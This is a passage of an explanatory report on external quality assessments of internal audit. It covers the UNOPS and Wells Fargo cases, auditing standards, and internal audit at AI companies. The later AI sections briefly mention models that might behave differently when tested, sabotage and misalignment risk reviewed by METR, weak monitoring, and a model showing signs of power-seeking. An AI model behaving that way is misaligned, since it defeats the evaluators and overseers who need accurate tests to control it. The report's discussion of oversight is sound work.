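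Roscher was an inspector with the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews management across the UN system. Her review of UNOPS paid particular attention to the independence of internal audit, though it was not an external quality assessment. She worked on it from May 2017 to May 2018 and interviewed the Executive Director, the deputy, 36 senior managers and other staff, and several members of the Executive Board. She concluded that the internal audit group "has the required independence".

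Roscher also had reservations. The Executive Board had not approved the latest audit charter. The head of the group reported on both administrative and operational matters to the Executive Director, who also approved the audit plan. The head had no term limit. Individual contractors filled five of the eight internal audit positions, and Roscher warned that turnover among them could affect the auditors' independence. She formally recommended rewriting the terms of reference of the Audit Advisory Committee, partly because its independence and the way its members were appointed fell short of good practice.

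The investments that later caused the trouble began in August 2018, after Roscher had finished. Under an initiative called S3i, UNOPS put almost $60 million into housing and renewable energy. The money went to companies connected to one British businessman, and by November 2022 they had repaid $6.2 million.

At the Executive Board's request, UNOPS then hired the accounting firm KPMG to find out what had gone wrong. KPMG conducted close to 100 interviews and read minutes, emails and contracts for its *Third-party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms* (2022). The review was not an external quality assessment either, and KPMG stressed that it was neither an audit nor a forensic investigation.

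| Year | Reviewer | Kind of review | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PricewaterhouseCoopers | External quality assessment | Top rating |
| 2018 | Roscher | UN inspection | Required independence present |
| 2021 | Not named | External quality assessment | Top rating |
| 2022 | The audit group itself | Self-assessment of independence | 11 recommendations |
| 2022 | KPMG | Review after the losses | Signs that the group could not work independently |

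KPMG's clearest criticism concerns access to the board. The charter promised the group "free and unrestricted access" to the Executive Board and the advisory committee. Roscher had relied on this promise as a safeguard, since it would let the head of the group report interference directly. KPMG checked whether UNOPS had put the promise into practice and found that it had not.

The advisory committee was a weak alternative because the Executive Director appointed its members and they depended on top management for information. KPMG found they had little authority to challenge management's decisions. The Executive Board had already closed Roscher's recommendation on the committee as implemented, after hearing about three new members and a merger with another advisory group. KPMG thought these changes had not resolved all the problems. An outsider should therefore be careful when an audit committee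 says the faults behind a failed assessment have been corrected.

Other criticisms concern investigations. The group had no mandate to investigate the Executive Director or the deputy, who led S3i. In March 2019 the UN's central oversight office passed the group an anonymous complaint that UNOPS was lending without competitive bidding and that someone had rigged the background checks on the borrower. The oversight office had jurisdiction over the deputy but said it could do nothing without evidence. Neither investigated at the time.

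That month, the group itself warned the two executives about payments between related parties in a UNOPS grant to an ocean charity with family ties to the borrower. UNOPS went ahead with $30 million in loans. The group opened investigations in 2020. In January 2021, after complaints to the Executive Director about their inquiries, its staff learned that they had to send communications about the investigations through the general counsel's office. People KPMG interviewed also spoke of possible interference. The group finished the investigations in August and October 2021, about two and a half years after the first complaint.

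The 2021 rating may still have been right. It covered internal audit, and the investigators had a separate assessment in 2020, which was also positive. The old standards also allowed a top rating despite considerable structural weaknesses, as at UNDP, and UNOPS's assessor may have suggested improvements in 2021 too.

But the top rating alone would have badly misled a reader. A year later the group assessed its own independence and made 11 recommendations, on matters such as direct access to the board, its budget and its auditors' contracts. KPMG agreed with them and called for "fundamental changes". Most of the problems behind the recommendations affect audits as much as investigations.

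KPMG acknowledged that it was looking back after the losses had become public. Hindsight probably made the 2019 warnings stand out more than they did at the time. But it does not account for the structural weaknesses, several of which Roscher had described before UNOPS made the first investment.

Timing may also have helped KPMG get better evidence. Its interviewees said they feared that challenging management would damage their careers. By the time they spoke to KPMG, UNOPS had put the deputy on leave. An assessor who visited earlier in 2021 would have been asking about interference while both executives were still in charge. People may have told KPMG more because they had less to lose, rather than because KPMG asked better questions.

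After the losses, UNOPS issued a new charter in August 2022 and raised the group's budget for 2023 by 87%, according to UNOPS's *Internal oversight arrangements* (2023), although nine of the group's 25 positions were still vacant. The group later reported that UNOPS had carried out all 11 recommendations and had moved auditors from contractor agreements to fixed-term appointments. The group also declared itself free from interference in 2023.

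In the same annual report it still cited the top rating from 2021. Even if that rating had been accurate, it described a function with a different charter, about half the budget and staff with less job security. The new arrangements may well be better, but the old rating is not evidence for them. The head of the group also still reports to the Executive Director, which is a familiar weakness.

### Wells Fargo: a good reporting line and missing audits

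Wells Fargo's chief auditor, David Julian, had the kind of reporting line assessors look for. He reported to the chair of the board's audit and examination committee and regularly presented to the directors. Yet between 2013 and 2016, thousands of the bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales goals, engaged in misconduct that included opening millions of accounts without customers' permission.

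The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, brought charges against Julian and Paul McLinko, the executive who led audits of the retail business. In its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency*, issued in January 2025, the OCC found that both had recklessly failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct or to escalate the problem. It fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million.

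The finding on planning is based largely on documents from the time. Julian had read newspaper articles about the misconduct in October and December 2013. From January 2014 through 2016, the bank's own risk reports almost always listed sales conduct among its five highest risks. In 2014, internal audit examined telephone and online sales but planned no audit of the misconduct in the bank's more than 6,000 branches.

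In 2015 the auditors planned to examine sales practices as part of an audit of how branches opened accounts. In October, McLinko approved removing sales practices from the audit. Julian's reports to the board committee in November 2015 and February 2016 still described the audit as covering "account opening and sales practices". Julian testified that he did not learn of the change until March 2016, and later reports to the committee did not mention it. When the scandal broke in September 2016, he wrote to a colleague that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did".

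The OCC also found that Julian, though he reported directly to the board, had falsely reassured the directors. According to the corporate secretary's notes of a meeting in May 2015, he told them that several audits had found nothing systemic. The directors had no way of knowing that none of those audits had tested for the misconduct in branches.

An external assessor could have caught some of this by comparing the bank's list of top risks with its audit plan. The gap between the two was fairly plain in 2014. By late 2015 the comparison would have been misleading, because the committee's papers listed an audit of sales practices, but that audit no longer covered them. The assessor would have had to open that audit's file and compare its final scope with what the board had been told.

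The case is weaker evidence about independence than it first appears. None of the OCC's three findings of misconduct against Julian was that he lacked independence. The third was that he failed to raise negative audit and regulatory findings when a committee discussed executives' bonuses. The OCC did find that McLinko had failed to maintain independence from the retail business he audited. A good score on Standard 7.1 for the whole function would not rule out such a failure, because the standard deals mainly with the chief audit executive's position, not with how close a deputy is to a business unit.

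Julian and McLinko argued that the OCC should have judged them only by the IIA's standards, which their experts believed they had met. The OCC rejected this, calling the IIA's rules "baseline standards" for internal auditors in general, and applied its own, stricter requirements for large banks. It still cited the IIA's requirement for a risk-based audit plan in support of its findings. A bank's internal auditors could therefore meet the IIA's standards and still fall short of what their regulator expects.

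The OCC's findings on planning and escalation do not mention an external quality assessment, so an outsider can't tell from them whether Wells Fargo's auditors held a passing rating at the time. The case is therefore not evidence that an assessor gave the wrong rating. The OCC's own examinations of the bank differ from external quality assessments in their standards and legal powers.

The two auditors had a serious defense. Julian's lawyers said the charges relied on hindsight. He argued in the proceedings that he had escalated what he knew, that the directors already had much of the information, and that monitoring the business was a reasonable substitute for testing controls while the bank was changing them. The OCC replied that no one could tell from monitoring whether the controls worked, and that constant change did not excuse leaving a high risk untested for years. It accepted one audit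 from 2013 as sufficient, so its finding on planning covers only 2014 to 2016.

In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian also accused the OCC of pursuing him to hide its own poor supervision, and of raising its original demand of $2 million because he refused to settle. He pointed to a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner blamed management and wrote that "it is not the failure of Audit to provide satisfactory coverage". The OCC acknowledged in 2017 that it had not acted on the bank's sales practices in time.

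That email is also limited evidence about how consistent assessments are. An examiner who looked at the audit function in 2015 defended it, while others at the same regulator later testified that it had failed. They were not rating it independently under the same conditions, and the later witnesses knew the outcome. Still, the disagreement shows how far opinions of the same auditors can differ among people with good access to the bank.

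Both men appealed, then settled without a ruling from a federal court. OCC (2025) announced settlements on 25 April of $100,000 for Julian and $50,000 for McLinko, with a personal cease and desist order for each. Julian's payment was 1.4% of the penalty imposed in January, and he hoped people would see that as a sign that the OCC never had a case. An OCC spokesperson told American Banker that the action was "warranted and fully supported".

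The size of the settlement is poor evidence either way, since both sides had reasons to avoid years of further litigation. The documents from 2013 to 2016 are more informative. They show that the auditors knew about the risk and did not test for it in the branches. Hindsight doesn't change that, but it makes it much harder to judge whether the auditors were reckless, as the OCC found, or made a mistake that many competent auditors would have made.

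## How external auditors and regulators use these assessments

External auditors regularly have to decide how far to trust internal auditors. If a company's internal auditors have already tested its payment controls, the external auditor can use some of that work instead of repeating it, which saves time and can lower the fee. But the external auditor is solely responsible for the opinion on the accounts. The rules for this decision give an external quality assessment a minor role, and even after a perfect rating, the external auditor must still check the internal auditors' work.

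### The steps in the auditing standards

The main international rules are in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors of US public companies instead follow *AS 2605* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a public body whose inspections replaced peer review for those auditors.

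Under ISA 610, the external auditor starts with three questions about the internal audit function:

1. Do its position in the company and its policies support the auditors' objectivity?
2. Is it competent?
3. Does it work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control?

If the answer to any of them is no, the external auditor may not use the function's work as audit evidence.

The first question covers much of the same ground as the IIA's Standard 7.1. The external auditor considers whether internal audit reports to the board or at least has direct access to it, whether it has other duties, and whether the board oversees its hiring and pay. Any restriction on what internal auditors may tell the external auditor is a bad sign, so refusing to hand over the last quality assessment would probably hurt the company's case. The IAASB asks only whether internal auditors' position in the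 company allows them to be objective enough. Even when it does, the IAASB does not regard them as independent of the company in the way an external auditor must be.

The American criteria are similar. The IIA's *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, which proposes changes to them, shows that external auditors judge internal auditors' competence by their education, experience and certifications, and their objectivity by their access to the board and who controls decisions about their employment.

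ISA 610 is stricter than an overall rating in that competence cannot make up for a weak position in the organisation, nor a strong position for a lack of competence. Under the Dutch scoring rules, an internal audit function can pass even if the chief financial officer must approve anything about its budget before the audit committee sees it. An external auditor might decide that other safeguards were adequate. But if they decided that this arrangement left the internal auditors' objectivity without adequate support, they could not use the function's work despite the pass.

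In its explanatory notes on the third question, the IAASB mentions external quality assessments as something a professional body may require, alongside other kinds of quality control. It does not say what rating a function needs, or that a pass is enough. The notes on objectivity don't mention assessments. An external auditor can still use the assessor's findings on reporting lines, but has to reach their own conclusion about them.

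If the answers to all three questions are satisfactory, the external auditor decides how much of the function's work to use. The external auditor must do more of the work directly when a task involves more judgment or the risk of a serious error in the accounts is higher. For example, the external auditor may be able to use internal auditors' observations of a stock count, but must judge for itself whether the company can stay in business.

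The external auditor then reads the relevant internal audit reports, checks that the evidence supports the conclusions, and repeats some of the tests. Suppose internal auditors examined 60 payments and reported that all had proper approval, when six did not. An external auditor who rechecks ten of the 60 at random has a 68% chance of picking at least one of the six. A quality assessment can't replace this step, because the assessor may have visited four years ago and probably never saw those payments.

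Repeating internal audit's tests won't reveal an audit that management kept off the plan, because there are no tests to repeat. This matters less to external auditors than to most outsiders, because they identify the risks in the accounts themselves and can test one that internal audit neglected.

Where the law allows, external auditors may also use internal auditors as assistants. The company must first agree in writing not to intervene in the work, and the internal auditors must agree to report any threat to their objectivity. The external auditor must ask them about interests and relationships that might bias them. The company can break its promise, but the external auditor's questions are about named people and a particular piece of work, so they are harder to answer with a general assurance.

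### How much weight the IIA wants a pass to have

The IIA's *Is an external QA a basis for a conclusion* "strongly encourages" external auditors to consider an assessment's results when they judge how reliable internal audit's work is. This is sensible because the assessor has already examined questions the external auditor must also answer, and the full report may point to weak files or an awkward reporting line.

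An external auditor who relies on these assessments may count their own opinion twice. An outsider who validates a self-assessment must interview the company's external audit partner. If the partner praises internal audit, the praise may contribute to a pass, which the partner may then cite as a reason to rely on internal audit. The assessor's own file reviews and interviews with directors are more useful to the partner than the rating, because they provide evidence beyond the partner's own opinion.

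AS 2605 already allows external auditors to take a recent external review of internal audit into account. The IIA proposed that auditors should ordinarily "ensure" that internal audit had passed an external assessment, and argued that this would replace subjective evaluations with an objective one, so the disagreement is over how much such a review should count.

The IIA has a reasonable point about consistency. Two audit firms may now judge the same internal audit function differently, and a common benchmark would make their decisions more predictable. But the assessor's rating is also a judgment, and the same scores can produce a pass or a fail depending on how they are combined. The proposal would move the judgment from the external auditor to an assessor whom the chief audit executive usually helped to choose. It would also penalize good functions that are too new to have been assessed,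 and it would increase demand for a service that the IIA sells.

The IIA's requests in 2026 were more cautious. In its letter of 15 May, *IIA Comments in Response to PCAOB Request for Public Comment* (2026), it asked the PCAOB to specify that external auditors "may" rely on an assessment. In its letter of 7 August, *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), it asked that the assessment be recognized as one basis for evaluating internal audit. It stressed that the external auditor would remain solely responsible for the opinion and would need just as much evidence as before.

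The August letter also cites ISA 610 as a model, since the IAASB revised it in 2013 while the American standard has changed little since 2003. Copying ISA 610 would modernize the American rules but would not give the IIA what it first asked for, because ISA 610 leaves the decision to the external auditor and makes a passing rating neither necessary nor sufficient.

The PCAOB has not taken up the idea. In November 2026 its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed current projects on subjects such as fraud, auditor independence and companies' ability to stay in business, but none on AS 2605. The PCAOB may add projects on other old standards later.

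### What external auditors do in practice

A favorable assessment made little difference to American auditors' plans in an early survey. Toerner (1990), in *An Investigation of the Effect of a Favorable External Quality Assurance Review*, sent questionnaires to partners, managers and senior staff of the "Big 7" accounting firms in 12 large cities. They budgeted slightly fewer hours for evaluating the internal audit department when it had received a favorable review. The reduction was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, and the review generally had no effect on the rest of the audit.

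The type of reviewer also generally made no difference. The auditors may have trusted all types equally, or they may have given the review so little weight that its source hardly mattered. The survey is old, and it measured the hours auditors planned rather than what they went on to do. It also covered only favorable reviews, although unfavorable ones are probably more informative.

A missing or mixed result is harder to interpret than a clean pass. An internal audit function may have no result because its assessment is not yet due, and an external auditor who treats it as if it had failed might needlessly repeat good work. When the result is mixed, the auditor should worry much more about a partial score for the evidence in the files than about one for the training budget.

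For *Reliance on the internal auditors' work* (2018), Argento, Umans and colleagues interviewed eight external auditors in Sweden at the four largest accounting firms in 2014. The auditors judged independence by where internal audit sat in the organization, whom it reported to and whether its staff had incentive pay. Quality assessors check most of these structural facts too. One auditor found objectivity hard to evaluate directly, so they looked at how internal audit had done the work and considered whether they would have reached the same conclusion themselves.

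Some auditors were much less thorough. One said that an hour was enough to assess internal audit's competence and quality and decide to trust it, after which they could sign off the relevant reports. A full external assessment is much more thorough than that, and this auditor would have benefited from reading one. Four of the eight said plainly that internal auditors were not independent. One thought it almost impossible to audit people you meet over coffee and at staff parties.

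Half of the interviewees said that their contact with internal auditors, which ranged from once a year to once a week, affected how much they trusted them. Regular contact gives an external auditor more chances to notice evasive answers than an assessor has on a single visit, but it can also make the auditor less critical. Clients often expect their external auditors to use internal audit's work to keep the fee down. One interviewee described the awkwardness of using work that "fundamentally cannot be properly used".

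In 2017 Argento and colleagues surveyed 2,901 Swedish auditors but got only 41 usable replies, or 1.4%. The respondents rated internal auditors' competence and professionalism as the most important of 14 factors in deciding whether to use their work. The 14 factors did not include external quality assessments or organizational independence, so the survey did not measure how much weight the respondents would have given to either.

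### What public authorities do with a rating

The PCAOB inspects audit firms, not internal audit functions, but its inspectors can examine whether a firm was justified in relying on internal audit. In a letter of 3 September, also titled *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), the IIA suggested that inspectors use conformance with its Standards as a benchmark, with the external assessment as evidence. Inspectors would then probably disagree less with one another. But audit firms might learn to put a passing rating in the file and look less closely at the internal audit function itself.

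Swedish rules require external auditors of financial companies to evaluate internal audit directly, even if they don't intend to use its work, according to the interviewees who had such clients. External auditors may therefore question a bank's internal auditors well before the next quality assessment.

In the Wells Fargo case, the US bank regulator treated the IIA's standards only as a baseline and applied stricter ones of its own, so a passing rating would not have been enough to decide the matter. The United Nations inspector who reviewed UNOPS in 2018 reported its top rating but also made her own inquiries. The Executive Board learned from her reservations about specific problems to correct, which it could not have identified from the rating alone.

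### What other readers lack

External auditors and public authorities can treat a rating as a starting point because they have other ways to get the information they need.

| Reader | Evidence beyond the rating | What they can do if unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| External auditor | Internal audit's reports, files and staff | Do the tests themselves |
| PCAOB inspector | The audit firm's reasons for relying on internal audit | Challenge the firm's decision |
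| Bank regulator | The bank's records, its own examinations, testimony | Bring charges and impose penalties |
| UNOPS's Executive Board | Reports from inspectors and internal audit | Commission an inquiry, as it did from KPMG |
| Investor with only a conformance statement | None | Ask for more, or decline to invest |

External auditors are in an especially comfortable position because they don't have to find out whether the chief financial officer pressures internal audit. If they have doubts, they can do the work themselves and charge for it. Investors who have doubts can't test the controls. A large investor or an insurer may be able to insist on seeing the assessor's report before signing a contract, but that depends on how much the company wants the deal.

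Investors also can't easily rely on the external auditor's judgment of internal audit. A clean opinion on the accounts doesn't mean that the external auditor trusted internal audit, since they may have distrusted it and done all the testing themselves. Even if they did trust it, their concern was work that affects the financial statements, so their trust may be weak evidence of how internal audit handles factory safety or data security. Some of the Swedish auditors pointed out that readers of an audit report may not know that the external auditor used internal audit's work, because companies' public reports don't disclose it. In its May letter, the IIA asked the PCAOB to describe in its public inspection reports how audit firms assess and use internal audit.

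## What an assessment would cover at an AI company

An external quality assessment at an AI company would judge how well the company's internal auditors work. It would provide only indirect evidence about the safety of the company's models. The assessment requires the company to have an internal audit function, and there is little public evidence on whether AI companies have one.

### Which AI companies have internal audit

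The case for internal audit at AI companies comes mainly from Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The 2024 revision of his paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) says that no frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, seemed to have an internal audit function. Schuett relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have kept such structures private or given them other names.

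Schuett's statement is more plausible for some companies than for others. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet are large listed companies, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as standard at listed firms. A listed company may well have internal auditors who test payments and data security but have never examined an AI model. Schuett would then be wrong about the company as a whole but right that nobody in internal audit checks its AI safety work.

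In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks on AI developers were still mostly about narrow technical questions. Specialist organizations tested particular models for dangerous abilities, and developers obtained security certificates. There was little evidence of similar checks on company-wide governance, or on whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what it will test, and what protections it needs, as its models become more capable.)

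Neither paper establishes whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, has an internal audit function today. Nor does either establish whom such a function would report to, whether it claims to conform with the Standards or whether an outsider has assessed it. The lack of a published assessment is only weak evidence that a company never had one, because most organizations keep the reports confidential.

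A company's own use of the term "internal audit" may not help much either. Schuett points out that people outside corporate governance often call any check by a company's own staff an internal audit. An engineer who tests a colleague's model has done an internal audit in this loose sense, even if both report to the same research director. The IIA's assessments apply only to a function that reports to the board and works under the Standards.

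### What current rules require

Several recent rules and agreements call for AI developers to have their safety work checked, but these checks differ from an external quality assessment.

| Source of the check | Who does it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, commitment 8 | Whoever the company makes responsible | Its processes for managing systemic risk |
| White House accord, second layer | An internal team | Whether safety controls work and problems get fixed |
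| White House accord, third layer | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether safety controls work |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | The developer |
| IIA Standard 8.4 | A qualified outside assessor | The internal audit function |

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must decide who will assess whether its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, document that decision and have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body. Internal audit is an obvious choice. But the code lets the company choose who does the assessment and how to organize it, and puts no direct obligations on an outside provider. A developer could therefore comply without adopting the Standards, in which case the five-year requirement would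 not apply.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes closer to the structure internal auditors would recognize. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, but Microsoft did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team checks that this monitoring and other controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them too, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding.

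*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team "to monitor model safety", hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The internal team could be an internal audit function, but need not be.

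Risk and compliance staff normally monitor safety. If the safety monitoring team helps decide whether to release models and answers to the head of research, it belongs to management, and an external quality assessment would not cover it. If it answers to the board committee and checks controls that other people run, it could become an internal audit function or part of one.

The accord also does not define who may do the external assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm might help design a company's safety controls and then give a favorable opinion on them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined. It also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the year-end deadline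 by signing a contract.

By comparison, the IIA's rules for its own assessors are quite developed. But an assessment under these rules is not a substitute for the accord's external audit, because it examines something different.

Illinois has gone further than the accord with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An annual audit will be much more current than an assessment that may be nearly five years old. If the auditors want to use some of internal audit's work, they will have to decide whether to rely on it, as external auditors of the accounts do, and an external quality assessment could help them decide. This is probably the most likely way for these assessments to become relevant to AI safety rules.

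### Schuett's argument and its limits

Schuett thinks internal audit could help AI developers in three ways, the first of which is finding risk management practices that don't work. Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do, to decide whether it is safe to release. The staff who run them often also built the model and want to release it, so they may play down worrying results. Internal auditors could question how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

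They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. The frameworks Schuett discusses include commitments to pause development or deployment if protections are inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the protections are good enough. An internal auditor could attend the meetings, interview the staff and read the documents to find out whether anyone seriously considered that the protections might be inadequate.

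The second benefit is a better-informed board. Part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may leave out what the board would not like to hear. Internal auditors give the board a second source and can report, for example, that the company's method of estimating risks is flawed. Schuett cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 after directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information. He does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

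Third, internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire them if they speak up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which could inform the board without publishing dangerous technical details. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal auditors. The role also depends heavily on their independence, because an engineer who confides in an auditor loyal to management may be worse off than if they had stayed silent.

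Schuett then considers three limitations:

- Internal audit slows things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing its GPT-4 model, and Schuett thinks that internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company. Alphabet's shares fell by 9% after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that example only shows that mistakes are expensive, not that internal auditors would have caught them.
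- Senior managers can capture the function. They often find informal ways to influence internal audit even when the reporting line is sound. Schuett's answer is to add outside checks, such as external auditors and independent red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- The benefits depend on the people. Few candidates know both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests hiring some auditors and training them in AI, and hiring some AI governance experts and training them in auditing.

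Schuett concludes that the limitations do not outweigh the benefits. This seems reasonable, but the studies he cites, which link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, come from other industries, and he had no internal audit function at a frontier developer to study. Fraud auditors also know what to look for, such as false invoices, whereas by Schuett's own account, methods for auditing frontier AI did not yet exist and good safety practice was still changing.

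An external quality assessment should help with the second limitation, since it is an outside check on internal audit itself. But assessors are much better at detecting a bad reporting line than at detecting informal pressure, which was Schuett's concern.

Schuett also expected the first developer with an internal audit function to get most of the public relations benefit. That gives a company a reason to set one up early, but also a reason to advertise it before it has done much. In a footnote, he mentions the concern that being seen to be audited can matter more to an organization's legitimacy than the substance of the audit. A conformance statement from a new internal audit function at an AI company could have this problem. Schuett thinks regulation will eventually be necessary and may have to require internal audit.

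### Judging the auditors, not the models

Suppose a company's safety framework forbids it to release a model until staff have tested whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Three kinds of checks might follow:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of the model | Can the model help someone make the weapon? |
| Internal audit | Did the company do the tests its framework requires and act on the results? |
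| External quality assessment | Did the internal auditors plan the audit properly, support their findings and report them to the board? |

The first and third answers can both be yes even when the model is dangerous. If the framework requires a weak test, internal auditors may correctly report that staff carried it out, and the assessor may correctly find that the auditors' file is in good order. Good internal auditors would also ask whether the test was any good, but they would need someone with the expertise to judge it.

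Internal audit could also get a good result by staying away from AI safety altogether. Its audits of payroll, purchasing and office leases could score highly for planning and evidence. The assessor might object if the company lists misuse of its models as a major risk but the audit plan doesn't mention it. IIA assessors noticed gaps of this kind at UN Women. At an AI company, the comparison between the risk list and the audit plan may be the most valuable part of the assessment for an outsider.

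Even when internal audit examines safety, the assessor may not read the files from those audits. If three of a function's 60 audits in a year concern AI safety, a random sample of ten has a 57% chance of including none of them. An assessor can avoid this by choosing audits from each subject, but may count AI safety as part of a broader subject such as technology.

Secrecy could reduce the sample further. An audit of how a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could be very useful to a thief. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to control internal auditors' access to such material, including tiered permissions and a clean room. The same precautions would make sense for outside assessors. If the company instead withholds its most sensitive files, the assessor will judge internal audit by its less important work.

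The assessor's expertise is another limit. The IIA requires someone on the team to hold an auditing certificate, but doesn't require anyone to know about machine learning. An assessor without that knowledge can see that an internal auditor took a course on AI or hired a consultant, but may not be able to judge whether the course or consultant was good enough. A company could ask for a team that includes a machine learning specialist.

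How much this matters depends on the audit. Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels:

- Model-level audits examine a model's behavior and abilities, and whether safeguards such as filters for dangerous answers are reliable. They are the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest.
- System-level audits examine what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents. Much of the expertise needed already exists among auditors of information technology.
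- Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, how staff raise concerns and who can override a safety rule. They use established methods and go out of date slowly.

An ordinary quality assessor could probably judge a governance-level file well. If internal auditors examined whether the chief executive had overruled a decision to delay a release, the assessor would know to look for the minutes, the emails and the report to the board. The assessor would be much less able to judge a model-level file. Schuett notes the concern that models might one day behave differently when being tested. If a model did, an audit file based on the test could look complete but be wrong about the model.

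AI companies also change faster than the assessment cycle allows for. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about 17 would come out in the five years between external assessments. An internal audit function that stayed the same could fall behind in that time, because methods that were adequate for the first model might be useless for the last.

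The IIA can set more specific rules through its topical requirements, which list the minimum points for internal auditors to cover when they audit a particular subject, such as cybersecurity. A topical requirement on AI would give assessors specific points to check in an AI audit file. It would not guarantee that internal audit examined the right models, and a checklist that suits a bank using a chatbot might omit much of what matters at the company that built the chatbot.

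### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an independent research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It also reviews Anthropic's arguments about how risky its models are. These reviews address what most outsiders want to know much more directly than a quality assessment does.

In March 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version. METR reviewed both a February version and a revised one it received in March, and described its process and the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. In May METR (2026) published another pair of reviews, of Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research and development. It promised an update if changes to Anthropic's public version affected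 METR's opinion.

Readers can see which argument METR examined and how its opinion developed, but outsiders usually do not see the draft or final report of an external quality assessment.

METR's October 2026 review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

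An external quality assessor would have had no reason to reach any of these conclusions. The assessor might have found that internal audit had tested the monitoring, documented the work well and reported the results to the board, which would be useful to know. But the assessor would not normally repeat the tests to check whether the monitoring worked well.

By contrast, METR reviews particular claims at particular times and depends on Anthropic for confidential material. Its reviews do not establish whether anyone inside the company would tell the directors if monitoring got worse a month later and an executive wanted to keep it quiet. A good internal audit function could tell them, and an external quality assessment is some evidence of whether the company has one.

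The two kinds of review also go out of date for different reasons. METR's agreement rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, so it would need to be reconsidered for a much more capable model. Such a model would not affect an internal audit function's passing rating, which could remain valid for years.

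## How an outsider could decide whether to rely on one

An outsider should first write down the claim they need to rely on. "Managers at this AI company can't keep bad news from the board" differs from "internal audit checked the safety tests properly", and an assessment may support only one of them. The six steps below start with the easiest. An investor may have to stop after the second or third, while a regulator can often do them all.

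### 1. Get the full report

A conformance statement may rest only on the internal audit function's opinion of itself, so the reader needs the assessor's report. A full report from the IIA's assessors covers the overall result, successful practices and conformance gaps. The best person to ask for it is the chair of the audit committee, who should have received a copy directly from the assessor. The reader should also ask for the plan to correct any deficiencies and find out how far it has progressed.

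A company's refusal to show its report should lower the reader's confidence somewhat, but it proves little because most companies keep these reports confidential. Suppose 100 companies have passed, 20 of them with a low score on independence. If 60 of the 80 with good scores show their reports, and only five of the other 20 do, then 15 of the 35 that refuse (43%) have the low score, compared with 20% of all 100. These numbers are invented, and the effect disappears if company lawyers refuse everyone. An offer to sign a confidentiality agreement removes the best innocent reason for refusing. If the company still refuses, the reader should proceed as if there had been no assessment.

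### 2. Check the date, the form and who hired the assessor

The reader should count the rating's age from the last day of fieldwork. At a fast-growing AI company, a rating more than two years old mostly describes internal audit as it used to be, even if the rating is still valid.

If the internal audit function assessed itself, the reader should find out how much work the validator did. The IIA expects the validator to determine that the self-assessment was complete and accurate. The number of audit files the validator reopened and any dissenting wording in the report give some idea of how thorough the validator was.

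The worst hiring arrangement is one in which an executive whose department internal audit examines picks a firm that also wants consulting work from the company. A favorable score on independence is then about as reliable as the company's own claim that its internal audit is independent. Criticism in the same report deserves extra weight, because the assessor had good reasons to leave it out.

### 3. Read three scores before the overall grade

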